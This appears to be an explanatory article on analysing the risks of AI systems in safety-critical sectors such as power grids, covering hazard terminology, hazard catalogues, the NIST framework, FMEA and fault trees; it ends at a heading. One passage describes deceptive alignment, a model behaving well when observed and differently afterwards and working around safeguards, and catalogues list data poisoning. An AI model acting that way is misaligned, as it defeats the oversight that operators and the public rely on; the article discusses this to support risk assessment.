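# Risk analysis of new AI systems in safety-critical sectors before large-scale rollout

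## What it means to analyse the risk of an AI system before rollout

Analysing the risk of an AI system means working out how it could cause harm in a particular use, how likely and how serious that harm would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. This matters most in safety-critical sectors such as health care, transport and energy, where a system's failure can kill or injure people or cut off an essential service. Engineers in aviation, rail, nuclear power and chemical processing developed methods for this over decades, first for machinery and then for software. Those methods only partly suit the AI systems now entering the same sectors.

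Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks in the United States. They contrast a model failure at a bank, which may cause a needless fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, which may cut off power or water. They see a precedent in the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also expect AI to displace staff gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong.

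*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short document for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists varied uses of AI: plant monitoring, diagnostic assistants, autonomous vehicles, systems that predict and maintain stability, and software agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own.

### The basic terms

Suppose a utility installs a model that reads sensor data from its power lines and opens a circuit breaker when a line has fallen. The developers trained it almost entirely on recordings from dry weather. During an ice storm, a line falls, but the model classifies the signal as normal, the breaker does not open, and someone touches the live wire.

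The thin training data is the risk source, an underlying cause in the system or its development. The missed detection is the failure. The fallen line that stays live is the hazard, a state that can lead to harm, and the electrocution is the harm. Risk is the likelihood of that harm combined with its severity, so the same flawed model poses less risk in a region where ice is rare.

A hazard can arise without any failure. If the specification tells the model to wait thirty seconds before cutting the power, to spare customers needless blackouts, the fallen line stays live for thirty seconds while every part of the system works properly. A failure can also be harmless, such as a missed detection on a line already out of service. This is partly why safety engineers organise their analysis around hazards. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based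 Systems* that the relation between individual failures and accidents is often hard to establish.

Some writers use "AI hazard" for a root cause, such as unrepresentative training data, and others use it for a dangerous state or event. *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, a blog post by Leone de Castris of the Alan Turing Institute, lists poor data quality and weak human oversight as risk sources, and inaccurate outputs and system failure as hazards. But its hazards also include damage to property and to health, which most safety engineers would call harms. Two lists of "AI hazards" may therefore describe the same dangers and have almost no entries in common.

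"Risk" also has two definitions. Leone de Castris finds that standards for running organisations, such as ISO 31000, define it as the effect of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives, which can be good or bad. Product-safety documents, including ISO/IEC Guide 51 and the European Union's AI Act, define it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Under the first definition, a well-insured utility might truthfully report a small risk to its own objectives even though people living under its power lines face a large risk of harm.

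### Random and systematic failure

Many safety methods were developed for parts that wear out. A manufacturer can test thousands of circuit breakers, record how often they fail, and use that rate to calculate risk. If each of two independent breakers fails to open once in a thousand demands, both will fail on the same demand about once in a million (0.001 × 0.001). Such failures are random, so nobody can predict when a given part will break, but the rate is stable and engineers can measure it. Failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers examine a design part by part to identify how each could fail and what would result, suits such equipment.

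Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that they come from a flaw in design, data or specification and recur whenever the same conditions do. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access a shared variable at the same time. A spare copy does not protect against such a flaw, because it has the same flaw. Two copies of the line-monitoring model would miss the same fallen line in the same storm, so the one-in-a-million figure would be wrong. A systematic failure may still look random, because the conditions that trigger it occur irregularly. The observed failure rate depends on how often those conditions occur, so a rate that the utility measured over a mild summer is a poor guide to the rate in January.

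Standards such as IEC 61508 assign each safety function an integrity level, which is a limit on how often the function may fail when needed. Developers cannot measure a program's failure rate as they would a spring's, so they work towards the level by using increasingly rigorous methods to build and check the program. This approach assumes that engineers can work out what a program will do from how they designed and built it.

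A learned model undermines that assumption. Its design, in Khlaaf's words, determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Engineers choose the architecture, the training data and the objective, and the behaviour emerges from training. No line of code in the utility's model makes it treat ice as normal, so a reviewer who reads all the code will not find the flaw. Khlaaf concludes that analysts cannot quantify the new kinds of failure as they could for older control equipment, which makes it hard to decide how much risk to tolerate. Khlaaf also concludes that many of the checks that give confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification, do not carry over to learned models, for which equivalents were missing or unfinished when Khlaaf wrote in 2023. The older methods are still useful for the code around the model. Khlaaf mentions a case in which an ordinary numerical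 error in that code led to uncontrolled acceleration.

### Safe, and working as intended

If a system's design does not determine its behaviour, developers have to steer it by other means, which researchers call alignment. Definitions differ, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that much current research defines alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". A system that behaves as intended may still be unsafe.

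Khlaaf argues that treating alignment with human values as safety is a category mistake. Alignment is a system requirement, meaning something stakeholders want from the system, whereas safety means preventing the system from affecting its surroundings in a harmful way. Engineers derive safety requirements by asking what harm could follow even when the system meets its specification. On this view, developers who treat "it does what we meant" as a safety finding have skipped the safety analysis. For example, a system requirement for an automated car might be that it gets into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement every time and still cause collisions.

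Later work supports the argument. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) uses the ISO/IEC Guide 51 definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", which does not depend on the makers' intentions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even successfully aligned systems do not necessarily make society safe, and calls for continuous adaptation to how AI systems, people and institutions interact.

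Khlaaf also makes a stronger claim, that alignment is not even a subset of safety, but there is a good argument against it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, which includes making systems operate reliably in accordance with human intent and values. The case for including alignment is strongest for capable systems that act on their own. A learned model may acquire aims that nobody specified. It may also behave well under observation and differently afterwards, a possibility known as deceptive alignment, and such a model could work around the safeguards that a risk analysis depends on. Research on preventing this aims to prevent harm, however it is classified. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects on similar grounds to defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because the definition would exclude projects that a focus on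 preventing harm would include.

Some researchers also treat harmlessness as part of the intent. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey, counts 32 papers that define alignment through safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests even when users try to get round the refusal. Under that definition, a system that breaks the constraint is not aligned. The survey also raises a concern similar to Khlaaf's, that researchers often take the norms behind these constraints from existing datasets without checking that they suit the people the system will affect.

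The dispute is narrower than it looks, because Khlaaf's own account of safety covers both harm from the intent itself and harm from failures to meet it. A misaligned model is a failure of the second kind. A risk analysis should therefore look for misalignment, but proof of alignment would not rule out harm from a bad or incomplete specification. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes roughly this approach, treating deceptive alignment as one hazardous event among others to be addressed in a risk assessment and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). The analysis of this hazard would be short for a model that only classifies signals from a power line, and much longer for an AI agent with authority to switch lines across a region.

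### The operational design domain

Analysts cannot judge a system's risk without knowing where it will run. The operational design domain states the conditions under which a system should work. The idea comes from automated driving, where the conditions include road type and weather. A vehicle that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. For a model that monitors power lines, the domain might specify the voltage, sensor type, temperature range and staff on duty.

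Writing down the domain makes the analysis finite. Analysts can ask what could go wrong under the stated conditions, and then what happens when the system operates outside them. In the example, if the written domain had included freezing weather, somebody would have looked for ice storms in the training data.

General-purpose models usually come without a statement of intended use. The same language model may draft letters, summarise patient records and answer questions in a control room, and a wrong number that is merely annoying in a letter could be lethal in a prescription. Khlaaf calls evaluating such models intractable because they have too many applications, and therefore too many risks. The proposed remedy is to assess the risks of each intended use separately. Aviation authorities similarly approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, rather than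 certifying a generic vehicle for all purposes.

Khlaaf extends the domain beyond roads and weather to suit AI in general. The description should cover the application, the people involved, the points where something can reach or influence the system (sensors, training data, interfaces), the protected characteristics of the people it affects, and the organisation's assets. It should also state what any "human in the loop" is meant to do, because risks are easier to miss when that role is vague.

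The proposal reduces the problem but does not solve it. Defining a domain in writing does not keep a model within it, and users can type any question into a text box. Leone de Castris also describes environments that change until the training data no longer represent them. Khlaaf covers domains in detail but leaves the estimation of likelihoods to future work.

### The steps, and who carries them out

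Once the domain is clear, risk management has four steps. Analysts first identify the hazards, using general hazard lists and methods such as fault trees, which trace a hazard back to the combinations of events that could cause it. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm. Next, they evaluate the risk against the level that the organisation, its regulator or society will tolerate. Finally, they treat any risk that is too high and estimate it again.

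Khlaaf estimates risk with an index that multiplies the probability of a hazard by its severity. Where figures are lacking, the index uses likelihood bands that run from "frequent" to "improbable". In one example, a language model's outputs disproportionately harm or benefit certain groups. Khlaaf rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten. Such estimates can be rough, since that band spans a factor of a hundred.

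Treatment can mean redesigning the system, adding a safeguard, narrowing the domain or deciding against deployment. The utility might fit a conventional relay that cuts the power regardless of the model's output, or hand the job back to its staff whenever the temperature drops below freezing. Some treatments are not technical. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who counts management procedures among the means of controlling hazards, alongside analysis and design.

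Khlaaf finds that people often confuse an organisation's risk management framework with the risk assessment of a single system. The framework is a continuous process for handling all of the organisation's risks. An assessment is one part of that process, and it identifies, evaluates and reports the risks of a particular system. A hospital could have an excellent framework and still know very little about the model it uses to triage emergency patients.

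### The NIST framework and its infrastructure profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a framework in this organisational sense. It is voluntary and intended for every sector and use. Of its four functions, Govern covers policies and responsibilities across the whole organisation, Map sets out the context and the risks, Measure assesses those risks, and Manage deals with them in order of priority. Organisations can apply the last three to a single system, which brings the framework close to an assessment. However, it leaves the level of tolerable risk to existing laws and sector rules, or to the organisation where no rules exist.

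NIST acknowledges that AI risks are hard to measure. Risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in operation, and risks that are hidden at first may grow as a system adapts. The company that develops a model and the company that deploys it may use different metrics, and the developer may not disclose its own. AI systems are also hard to compare with people because they carry out tasks differently. These problems matter greatly when deciding whether to roll out a system, because there is no evidence yet from full operation.

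NIST published the first version of the framework in January 2023 and is now revising it, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. NIST also issues profiles that adapt the framework to a particular technology or setting, including one for generative AI released in July 2024. On 7 April 2026 it released the concept note by Sheh and Stanley, which starts work on a profile for critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to point operators to specific practices and help them state their requirements to developers and suppliers. The needs it is to address include deterministic behaviour, explainability, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, meaning that performance declines gradually. Determinism will be hard for many learned models to achieve, and the note gives the example of autonomous robots and vehicles paired with deterministic fail-safe controllers and redundant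 safety systems.

NIST now uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence. President Trump signed an executive order replacing the older term on 29 September 2026, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence*, listed the infrastructure profile only as a concept note in its update of 30 September 2026. In the note, NIST asks infrastructure operators and others for use cases, points of confusion and gaps in existing guidance, so it is more a request for material than a set of instructions that a utility could follow.

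## How catalogues of AI hazards are built

Analysts rarely identify hazards from scratch. In machinery safety, they can take a published list, such as the one in Annex I of the European Union's machinery directive, and check whether each item applies to their machine. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) set out to give AI developers a similar list in *AI Hazard Management*. Other researchers, standards committees and security agencies have published their own. These catalogues differ greatly in length and in what counts as an entry, partly because their compilers started from different material.

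### The raw materials

Catalogues of AI hazards usually start from research papers. For *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, Steimers and Schneider (2022) collected risk sources from the machine learning literature to make a list for workplace protective devices and assistance systems. They compared the list with a survey of quality-assurance methods, the requirements in the draft EU AI Act and the ongoing work of the international standards committee for AI, and found no technical gaps. Finally, they checked whether anyone using the list would have had to address the defects that investigators found after recent fatal accidents. Weak hardware had caused some of the accidents but was not on the list, so they added it.

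Accident records can therefore correct a list of hazards even when the documents all agree with it, and they can also be the source of one. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes two lists made this way, one from 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI and the other, by the research organisation MITRE, from 135 incidents with chatbots. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident explorer also lets users compare cases by type of risk, severity and number of people affected. But incident records contain only what somebody noticed and reported, and there are none for a kind of system that has never been in service. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from a count of incidents without also knowing how often the systems ran without trouble.

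Experts supply material that searches miss. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered 74 published frameworks for classifying AI risks. Keyword searches found 21 of them, and following citations turned up another 13. The remaining 40 came from recommendations, mostly by experts.

Standards and laws are the other main sources. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports on a project that matched more than 1,000 governance documents to lists of risks, industry sectors and other categories. Laws rarely list risks, so catalogue compilers have to infer them from the duties the laws impose.

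Catalogues also borrow from each other. *AI Hazard Management* lists 24 entries, citing Steimers and Schneider for nine of them and an ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety for seven. Finding the same entry in several catalogues is therefore weaker evidence of its importance than it seems, since the compilers may have read the same few papers.

### From a legal text to forty risk sources

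People compiling a catalogue of AI hazards have to extract candidate entries from their source material, merge duplicates, sort the results into categories and check that others would have sorted them the same way. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) documents each of these steps for Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, which set the requirements for high-risk systems.

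They first split the text into 111 candidate obligations, using the Act's numbering and the words "shall", "must" and "may" as markers. They dropped four from Article 8, which only tells providers to comply with the articles that follow, and seven that grant a permission instead of imposing a duty. They also dropped six that concerned the European Commission, the bodies that certify products, or the Act itself, and seven that only introduced the requirements after them, which left 87.

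Four raters then sorted the 87 requirements into three groups: those that address an AI-specific risk, call for a process or call for a document. A vote counted for 1 if the rater was highly confident, 0.66 if moderately confident and 0.33 otherwise, so one highly confident rater could outvote two doubtful ones. Only 27 requirements (31%) were classed as AI-specific, compared with 40 as processes and 20 as documents. None of the 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, were classed as AI-specific, because the article leaves providers to identify the risks themselves.

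The team measured agreement between the raters with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If raters agree on 80% of items and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The raters reached 0.69 overall but only 0.61 on whether a requirement addresses an AI-specific risk, which is the bottom of the range conventionally called "substantial". One pair of raters scored 0.46 on that question. All four raters had backgrounds in AI engineering or research and worked at the same institution. As Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge, their agreement shows that people like them can apply the rules consistently, not that they read the law correctly.

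The raters also wrote a short label for the risk behind each requirement that they considered AI-specific. For example, the duty to use training data that are relevant, complete and as free of errors as possible led to the labels "irrelevant data", "incomplete data" and "erroneous data". The raters produced 107 labels for 44 requirements. Two researchers, who could not see which rater had written which label, separately merged labels with the same meaning and then settled their differences by discussion. They kept labels from the 17 requirements that the vote had placed in another group, so a single rater could propose a risk.

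The resulting list has 40 risk sources at very different levels of detail. It includes "Vulnerability against cybersecurity-related attacks" as well as two examples of it, "data poisoning" and "adversarial input". The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how many separate dangers the Act covers. The team calls the list a minimum set and notes that the requirements do not explicitly address distribution shift or emergent behaviour, which other catalogues usually include.

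### The Siemens framework

*AI Hazard Management*, from an overlapping group of researchers at Siemens, combines a catalogue with a procedure for using it. By "AI hazards" it means risk sources. The team drew them from literature on several sectors and disciplines, but tailored this first version to one industrial project. Most of the entries therefore concern deep neural networks. Arranged by the earliest stage at which each can arise, the 24 entries are:

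| Earliest stage | Entries |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Inadequate specification of the operational design domain; inappropriate degree of automation; inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient development documentation; inappropriate transparency to end users; missing hardware requirements; poor model design choices |
| Data collection and preparation | Untrustworthy data source; lack of data understanding; discriminative data bias; harm to users' data privacy; incorrect labels; data poisoning; insufficient data representation; problems of synthetic data; inappropriate data splitting |
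| Modelling | Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; unreliability in corner cases; lack of robustness; uncertainty concerns |
| Evaluation and deployment | Operational data issues |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Data drift; concept drift |

Inappropriate data splitting means letting test data leak into development, which makes the final test results look better than they should. Uncertainty concerns arise when a model's outputs come without a reliable measure of confidence. Data drift is a change in the inputs over time, while concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer.

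Schnitzer and colleagues classify each hazard on three axes. One is the life-cycle stage at which developers should deal with it, and a hazard can belong to several stages.

The second axis, the mode, indicates which methods are suitable. Eleven entries are technical, so developers can measure and treat them with numerical methods. To detect overfitting, for example, they compare the model's performance on training data with its performance on held-out validation data. Ten entries are procedural and come from mistakes in how people work. No metric specifically measures a poor choice of model, for example, so the framework suggests that the developer write down the reasons for the choice. The other three (data bias, privacy and explainability) are socio-technical. Metrics exist for some of these problems, but people still have to decide what counts as fair or private enough.

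The level shows where the problem lies and therefore who should act. Nineteen entries are at the level of the AI system, meaning the software, where the developer is mainly responsible. The other five concern the whole application, including its hardware and surroundings, and require a wider group that includes domain experts.

At each stage of the life cycle, the team filters the catalogue twice. It first uses the labels to keep only the hazards that can arise at that stage. Domain experts and data scientists then remove those that are irrelevant to this particular use, and record a reason for every decision.

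For each remaining entry, the team chooses an assessment method and sets an acceptance criterion suited to the use. If the result is not tolerable, the team applies a remedy, assesses again and checks for side effects, since a remedy that makes a model more robust can lower its overall accuracy. The cycle ends when the system meets all the criteria or the team concludes that it cannot, in which case the framework requires a warning to the developer and additional safeguards. The team documents every step so an auditor can later see what it considered, what it dropped and why.

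The first filter depends on accurate labels. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious examples in the training data, is labelled only as a data-stage hazard. A team reviewing a system in operation would therefore not see the entry, even if the model is regularly retrained on data from the field. To see it, the team would have to treat every retraining as a return to the data stage.

### The power-grid case

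The framework's published case resembles the fallen power line discussed earlier. A high-impedance ground fault occurs when a live conductor touches something that conducts poorly, such as dry soil, so that only a small current leaks away. These faults can start wildfires, but conventional protection may not detect them and even specialists find them hard to identify. A deep neural network uses voltage and current measurements over time to detect whether a fault is present. The network only raises an alarm, and a person decides what to do.

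Schnitzer and colleagues work through four of the 24 entries, starting with discriminative data bias. This entry passes the first filter at the data stage but not the second, because the network uses only electrical measurements. The team records that reason and does no further work on the entry. The decision is sensible if bias means treating people differently by sex or ethnicity. But if most of the recordings came from newer lines in cities, people in the countryside could still receive worse protection, and the team would have to notice that problem under another entry, insufficient data representation.

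Lack of robustness comes up at the modelling stage. The case describes inputs crafted by an attacker as "extremely unlikely", because creating them and getting them into the system would take extreme effort, so the proposed test covers only noisy measurements. It simulates disturbed signals and sets a limit on how far performance may fall compared with the original data. If performance falls further, the developers retrain the network with disturbed examples, then recheck its robustness and overall performance.

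Transparency to end users has no simple metric. The users here are grid experts, so the team judges what they need to know and proposes a dashboard that shows the input data behind each alarm. The fourth entry, data drift, is relevant because grids differ in size and climate, and because the climate is changing. The team plans to retrain the network with local data before moving it to another grid, and to compare incoming data with the training data regularly.

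The case is weak evidence that the framework works. The team simulated the procedure in an interview with the project's lead data scientist and domain expert, which took four hours over three sessions, instead of running it alongside the project. The team reports no thresholds or test results, and its account of robustness assumes that the network has failed the test. It nevertheless concludes that the case demonstrated the framework's effectiveness. The case does show that people who know a project well can answer the framework's questions in a short time, but it cannot show whether the questions uncovered anything the project would otherwise have missed.

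The published account also leaves out 20 entries, including insufficient data representation and unreliability in corner cases. An analyst would expect those two entries to cover cases such as a model trained in dry weather failing in an ice storm.

The dismissal of attack deserves particular caution because the case bases it on a judgement about effort, without analysing who might attack or how. The dismissal also covers only one route of attack, and the case does not discuss data poisoning, which is a separate entry. A later study of a driverless regional train, in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), also excludes such attacks, rating their likelihood as "negligibly small", but it requires a team with safety, AI and domain expertise to approve the argument.

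### The MIT repository

The AI Risk Repository is a catalogue of risks that its compilers copy from published frameworks, keeping the original wording as far as possible. The first version, in August 2024, contained about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. The March 2026 version has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

The original search covered the Scopus database and seven preprint servers and, with citation trails and early expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records. Software that learned from the reviewers' decisions ranked the records by likely relevance, and the reviewers screened 7,945 and left the other 9,343 unread. They nearly missed an important source as a result. One of the four key papers they expected the search to find was still several thousand places down the queue when they were ready to stop. After they switched the software to a different model, the paper appeared within the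 first two records.

Slattery and colleagues kept duplicate risks as separate entries and sorted the risks with two classification schemes. For each one, they took an existing scheme, tried it on a sample of risks, changed it where risks did not fit, and repeated the trials and changes until the scheme was stable. The Causal Taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy divides seven domains, such as "privacy & security", into a total of 24 subdomains.

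The codes for the fallen power line depend heavily on what the coder focuses on. Someone who looks at the missed detection would record an AI system, an unintentional outcome and a time after deployment, while someone who looks at the developers' choice of dry-weather recordings would record humans and a time before deployment. One reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary. Nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would assign the same codes.

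The total of 1,725 includes both broad categories, such as "privacy risks", and narrower ones, such as leaks of sensitive information. It therefore measures how much people have written about AI risk more than how many different risks there are.

On average, a framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7% of frameworks mention risks from interactions between AI systems, which could matter on a power grid where different companies' software agents respond to the same signals. Some frameworks, such as those about language models, are not meant to cover everything. But an organisation that uses a single framework as its checklist will probably leave large areas unexamined.

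### Lists from agencies and standards bodies

Official lists are much shorter. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals. The guidance includes a table of ten risks, each with its likely effects and references to advice on reducing it.

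The first risk in the table is cybersecurity, which the grid case set aside. The table also covers poor data quality, model drift, lack of explainability, false alarms that overload operators, regulatory compliance, dependence on AI, poor interoperability, added complexity and unreliability. The Siemens list omits or barely mentions several of these, because they concern the plant and its staff more than the model. For instance, operators who depend on AI may overlook a danger because the AI did, and may forget how to run the equipment by hand. In the entry on reliability, the agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

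ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risk, takes a broader approach. Its annexes describe common risk sources and objectives, according to the catalogue page for the European edition, iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*. The risk sources in ISO/IEC 23894:2023 fall under seven headings:

- complexity of the environment
- lack of transparency
- level of automation
- machine learning
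- hardware
- the system's life cycle
- technology readiness

Five of these have close counterparts in Steimers and Schneider's list. One is hardware, which they identified as a source only by studying accidents. Headings this broad can apply to almost any system, but they leave nearly all the detail to the analyst. For example, a developer can write a test for incorrect labels much more easily than for "machine learning".

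### Can a catalogue be complete?

A classification can be trivially complete if it has a category for everything else. The Causal Taxonomy has one for risks that arise from interactions between humans and AI systems, or whose cause is unclear, and 21% of the coded risks fall into it. Such a category does not help an analyst think of risks that nobody has described.

Compilers of a hazard catalogue cannot prove that it includes every important danger. Steimers and Schneider came close to a fair test of their list by using fatal accidents, and the list failed once. Even this test could reveal only missing hazards that had already killed somebody. The AI Risk Repository depends on published work and deliberately excludes frameworks for single sectors. Slattery and colleagues suggest that specialised lists may better serve readers with a narrow interest, such as medical diagnostics. The largest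 catalogue could therefore be missing the entries most relevant to a hospital or a utility.

The way a catalogue is compiled can also hide gaps. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dangers that AI poses to workers. The search produced 25,925 records, and 216 sources remained after screening, including five found by hand. The lead author had already drawn up 14 categories from an earlier reading of the literature, and the review neither added nor removed any. The 14 may have been well chosen, but reviewers who sort papers into ready-made categories are less likely to notice that one is missing. The MIT team revised its scheme repeatedly, which gave cases that fit poorly more chance to change it.

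The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale in the study of the driverless train. Its developers list conditions that the track-detecting camera system must withstand, including sensor noise, bad weather, poor light and dust on the lens. Schnitzer and colleagues admit that they can hardly show that this list is complete, so they require a separate search for unknown conditions that degrade performance.

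### Causes mixed with harms

Many catalogues list causes and harms together. Schulte and colleagues treat "hazard" and "risk" as synonyms in their review, and count harms and threats as hazards too. Their categories include physical trauma, which is a harm, and dependence on AI, which can cause harm. The agencies' table includes a cause (lack of explainability), an effect (unnecessary downtime) and a duty (regulatory compliance).

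This causes a problem when analysts score the entries one by one. Suppose a model drifts, raises false alarms and distracts an operator, who then makes a dangerous mistake. The agencies' table has separate entries for drift and operator overload. Analysts who score both may count the same accident twice, or they may treat the entries as unrelated and miss that drift can lead to overload.

Slattery and colleagues found that existing frameworks tended to describe either how risks arise or what harm they do, and that no single scheme could cover both, so they built two. The separation is still imperfect, since the Domain Taxonomy has subdomains for both a type of harm (environmental harm) and a source of risk (lack of transparency).

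The Siemens list keeps fairly strictly to causes. This avoids double counting, but harms such as wildfire and electrocution are not among its 24 entries. Analysts have to work out for themselves how data drift could lead to a missed fault, and a missed fault to a fire. They also need to know how bad the fire would be before they can decide how much drift to tolerate.

### No probabilities, and no context

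None of these catalogues gives the likelihood that its entries will cause harm in a given system. This is partly unavoidable, because likelihood depends on where and how a system runs. But it leaves users without a way to set priorities, and they may be tempted to rank hazards by number of publications instead. In the review by Schulte and colleagues, 120 sources discuss job loss and related threats, while 27 discuss physical trauma. Schulte and colleagues warn that such counts do not show how large or how certain a hazard is. Researchers at MIT have separately asked experts which AI risks they expect to be the most severe.

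A more serious objection is that these catalogues lack context. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) repeats an observation that gave rise to the field of system safety, that engineers cannot make a system safe just by analysing its technical parts in isolation. A list of faults in data and models encourages that kind of analysis. It omits hazards such as a supervisor silencing an alarm because it has been wrong all week, unless an analyst thinks to add them.

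A list of risks achieves little if nobody applies it, as the agencies' own guidance illustrates. A few pages after the table of ten risks, CISA and its partners present a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Under "risk", the assessment mentions only that a mistake could lead the company to replace equipment too early. Elsewhere it calls for reliable detection, but it never mentions that the model could miss a failure, even though the table includes the risk that operators may miss critical information when the AI misses it.

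### Lists as prompts

Compilers generally accept these limits and argue for a more modest use. Neil Thompson of the MIT team described the repository as a checklist for finding shortcomings in organisations' responses, in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. Peter Slattery, its lead author, told MIT CSAIL he worried that decision-makers who consult incomplete overviews could develop "collective blind spots". The AI Act study similarly presents its 40 risk sources as a starting point that users should extend. On this view, a catalogue is useful if it prompts someone to ask a question they would otherwise have missed, but people who know the system have to answer it.

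In the train study, the entry "inaccurate data labels", which could apply to almost any trained model, led the developers of the track detector to a problem too specific for any general catalogue. People label the detector's images by marking the pixels that show the track. One person might mark only the metal rails, while another marks the whole track structure, and a model trained on both would learn inconsistent boundaries for the track. Schnitzer and colleagues turn this into specific requirements, including written labelling guidelines and a test of whether the labellers know them.

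This defence is convincing up to a point, but it depends on people continuing to think after they reach the last entry. A team under pressure may treat the list as the whole task, particularly if an auditor will check that every row has an answer. The Siemens requirement to justify each exclusion in writing offers some protection, because a reviewer can challenge a weak reason such as the one given for ignoring attacks, but it doesn't help with dangers that were never on the list.

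There is also little direct evidence that catalogues improve an analysis. Neither the grid case nor the train study compares a team that used the list with one that did not, and the MIT team has not formally tested how well outsiders can use its categories. A trial would be fairly simple to run. Two groups of engineers could analyse the same system, one with a catalogue and one without, and independent specialists could compare the hazards each group found.

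## From a general list to the hazards of one deployment

A catalogue can list unrepresentative training data as a possible hazard, but a utility still has to find out which weather is missing from its own recordings, how its breakers would behave as a result, and who lives under the lines. Most methods for tracing these connections predate machine learning, and none fits it perfectly.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

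Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, to the effects of their failures. The team usually scores each failure for occurrence, severity and detectability, with higher detectability scores for failures that are harder to detect, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. If engineers score failing to detect a fallen line at 4 for occurrence, 9 for severity and 8 for detectability, each out of ten, the risk priority number is 288. A blown indicator lamp with scores of 6, 2 and 1 gets 12, so it can wait.

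Radiotherapy departments use the method heavily, and some of their newest machines rely on AI. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 analyses, 48 of which used FMEA in its standard form. The most common cut-off for a high-risk failure was 100, but both cut-offs and scales varied widely between teams. Hindmarsh and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers between hospitals. The multiplication can also mislead within a single hospital. A rare, fatal failure that scores 2, 10 and 5 gets 100, and so does a frequent nuisance that scores 10, 2 and 5. Sixteen of the studies added a separate threshold for severity, which helps to catch rare, fatal failures.

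FMEA requires analysts to divide a system into parts and list the ways each part can fail. A neural network has no smaller parts that engineers can examine in this way, so the list may have only one entry, "gives the wrong answer". FMEA also tends to cover one failure at a time, so it can miss accidents in which several failures combine or no part fails.

Analysts rarely check an FMEA against later experience, but Wegener and colleagues in Germany did so for an AI-driven radiotherapy system in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (2024). Before treating patients, they listed 122 failure modes based only on training and test runs. They revisited the list after a year and 400 treatment sessions. Some of the original concerns turned out not to apply, and the safety reports included several failures that nobody on the team had anticipated.

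### Fault trees

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event back to its causes. Suppose the event is that a fallen line stays live. This happens if the breaker jams, or if neither the AI model nor a conventional protective relay sends the command to open it. Engineers connect the jammed breaker and the missing command with an OR gate, because either is enough to keep the line live. Under the missing command, they connect the model's failure and the relay's failure with an AND gate, because both devices must miss the fault. They keep breaking down the causes until they reach events whose probabilities they can estimate, and then combine those probabilities.

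The calculation depends on its assumptions about independence. Suppose the model misses one fallen line in 100 and the relay misses one in ten. If the misses are independent, one line in 1,000 is missed by both. But relays are most likely to miss faults that leak very little current, and the model may be more likely to miss those faults too. If the relay misses every fault that the model misses, one line in 100 is missed by both, ten times as many. This is a common-cause failure, in which several units fail together because they share a flaw or a condition.

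Fault trees do handle combinations of failures, which is why nine of the 11 radiotherapy studies that used them also used FMEA. However, a tree contains only the causes somebody thought of, and a missing branch lowers the calculated risk.

### Safety as a control problem

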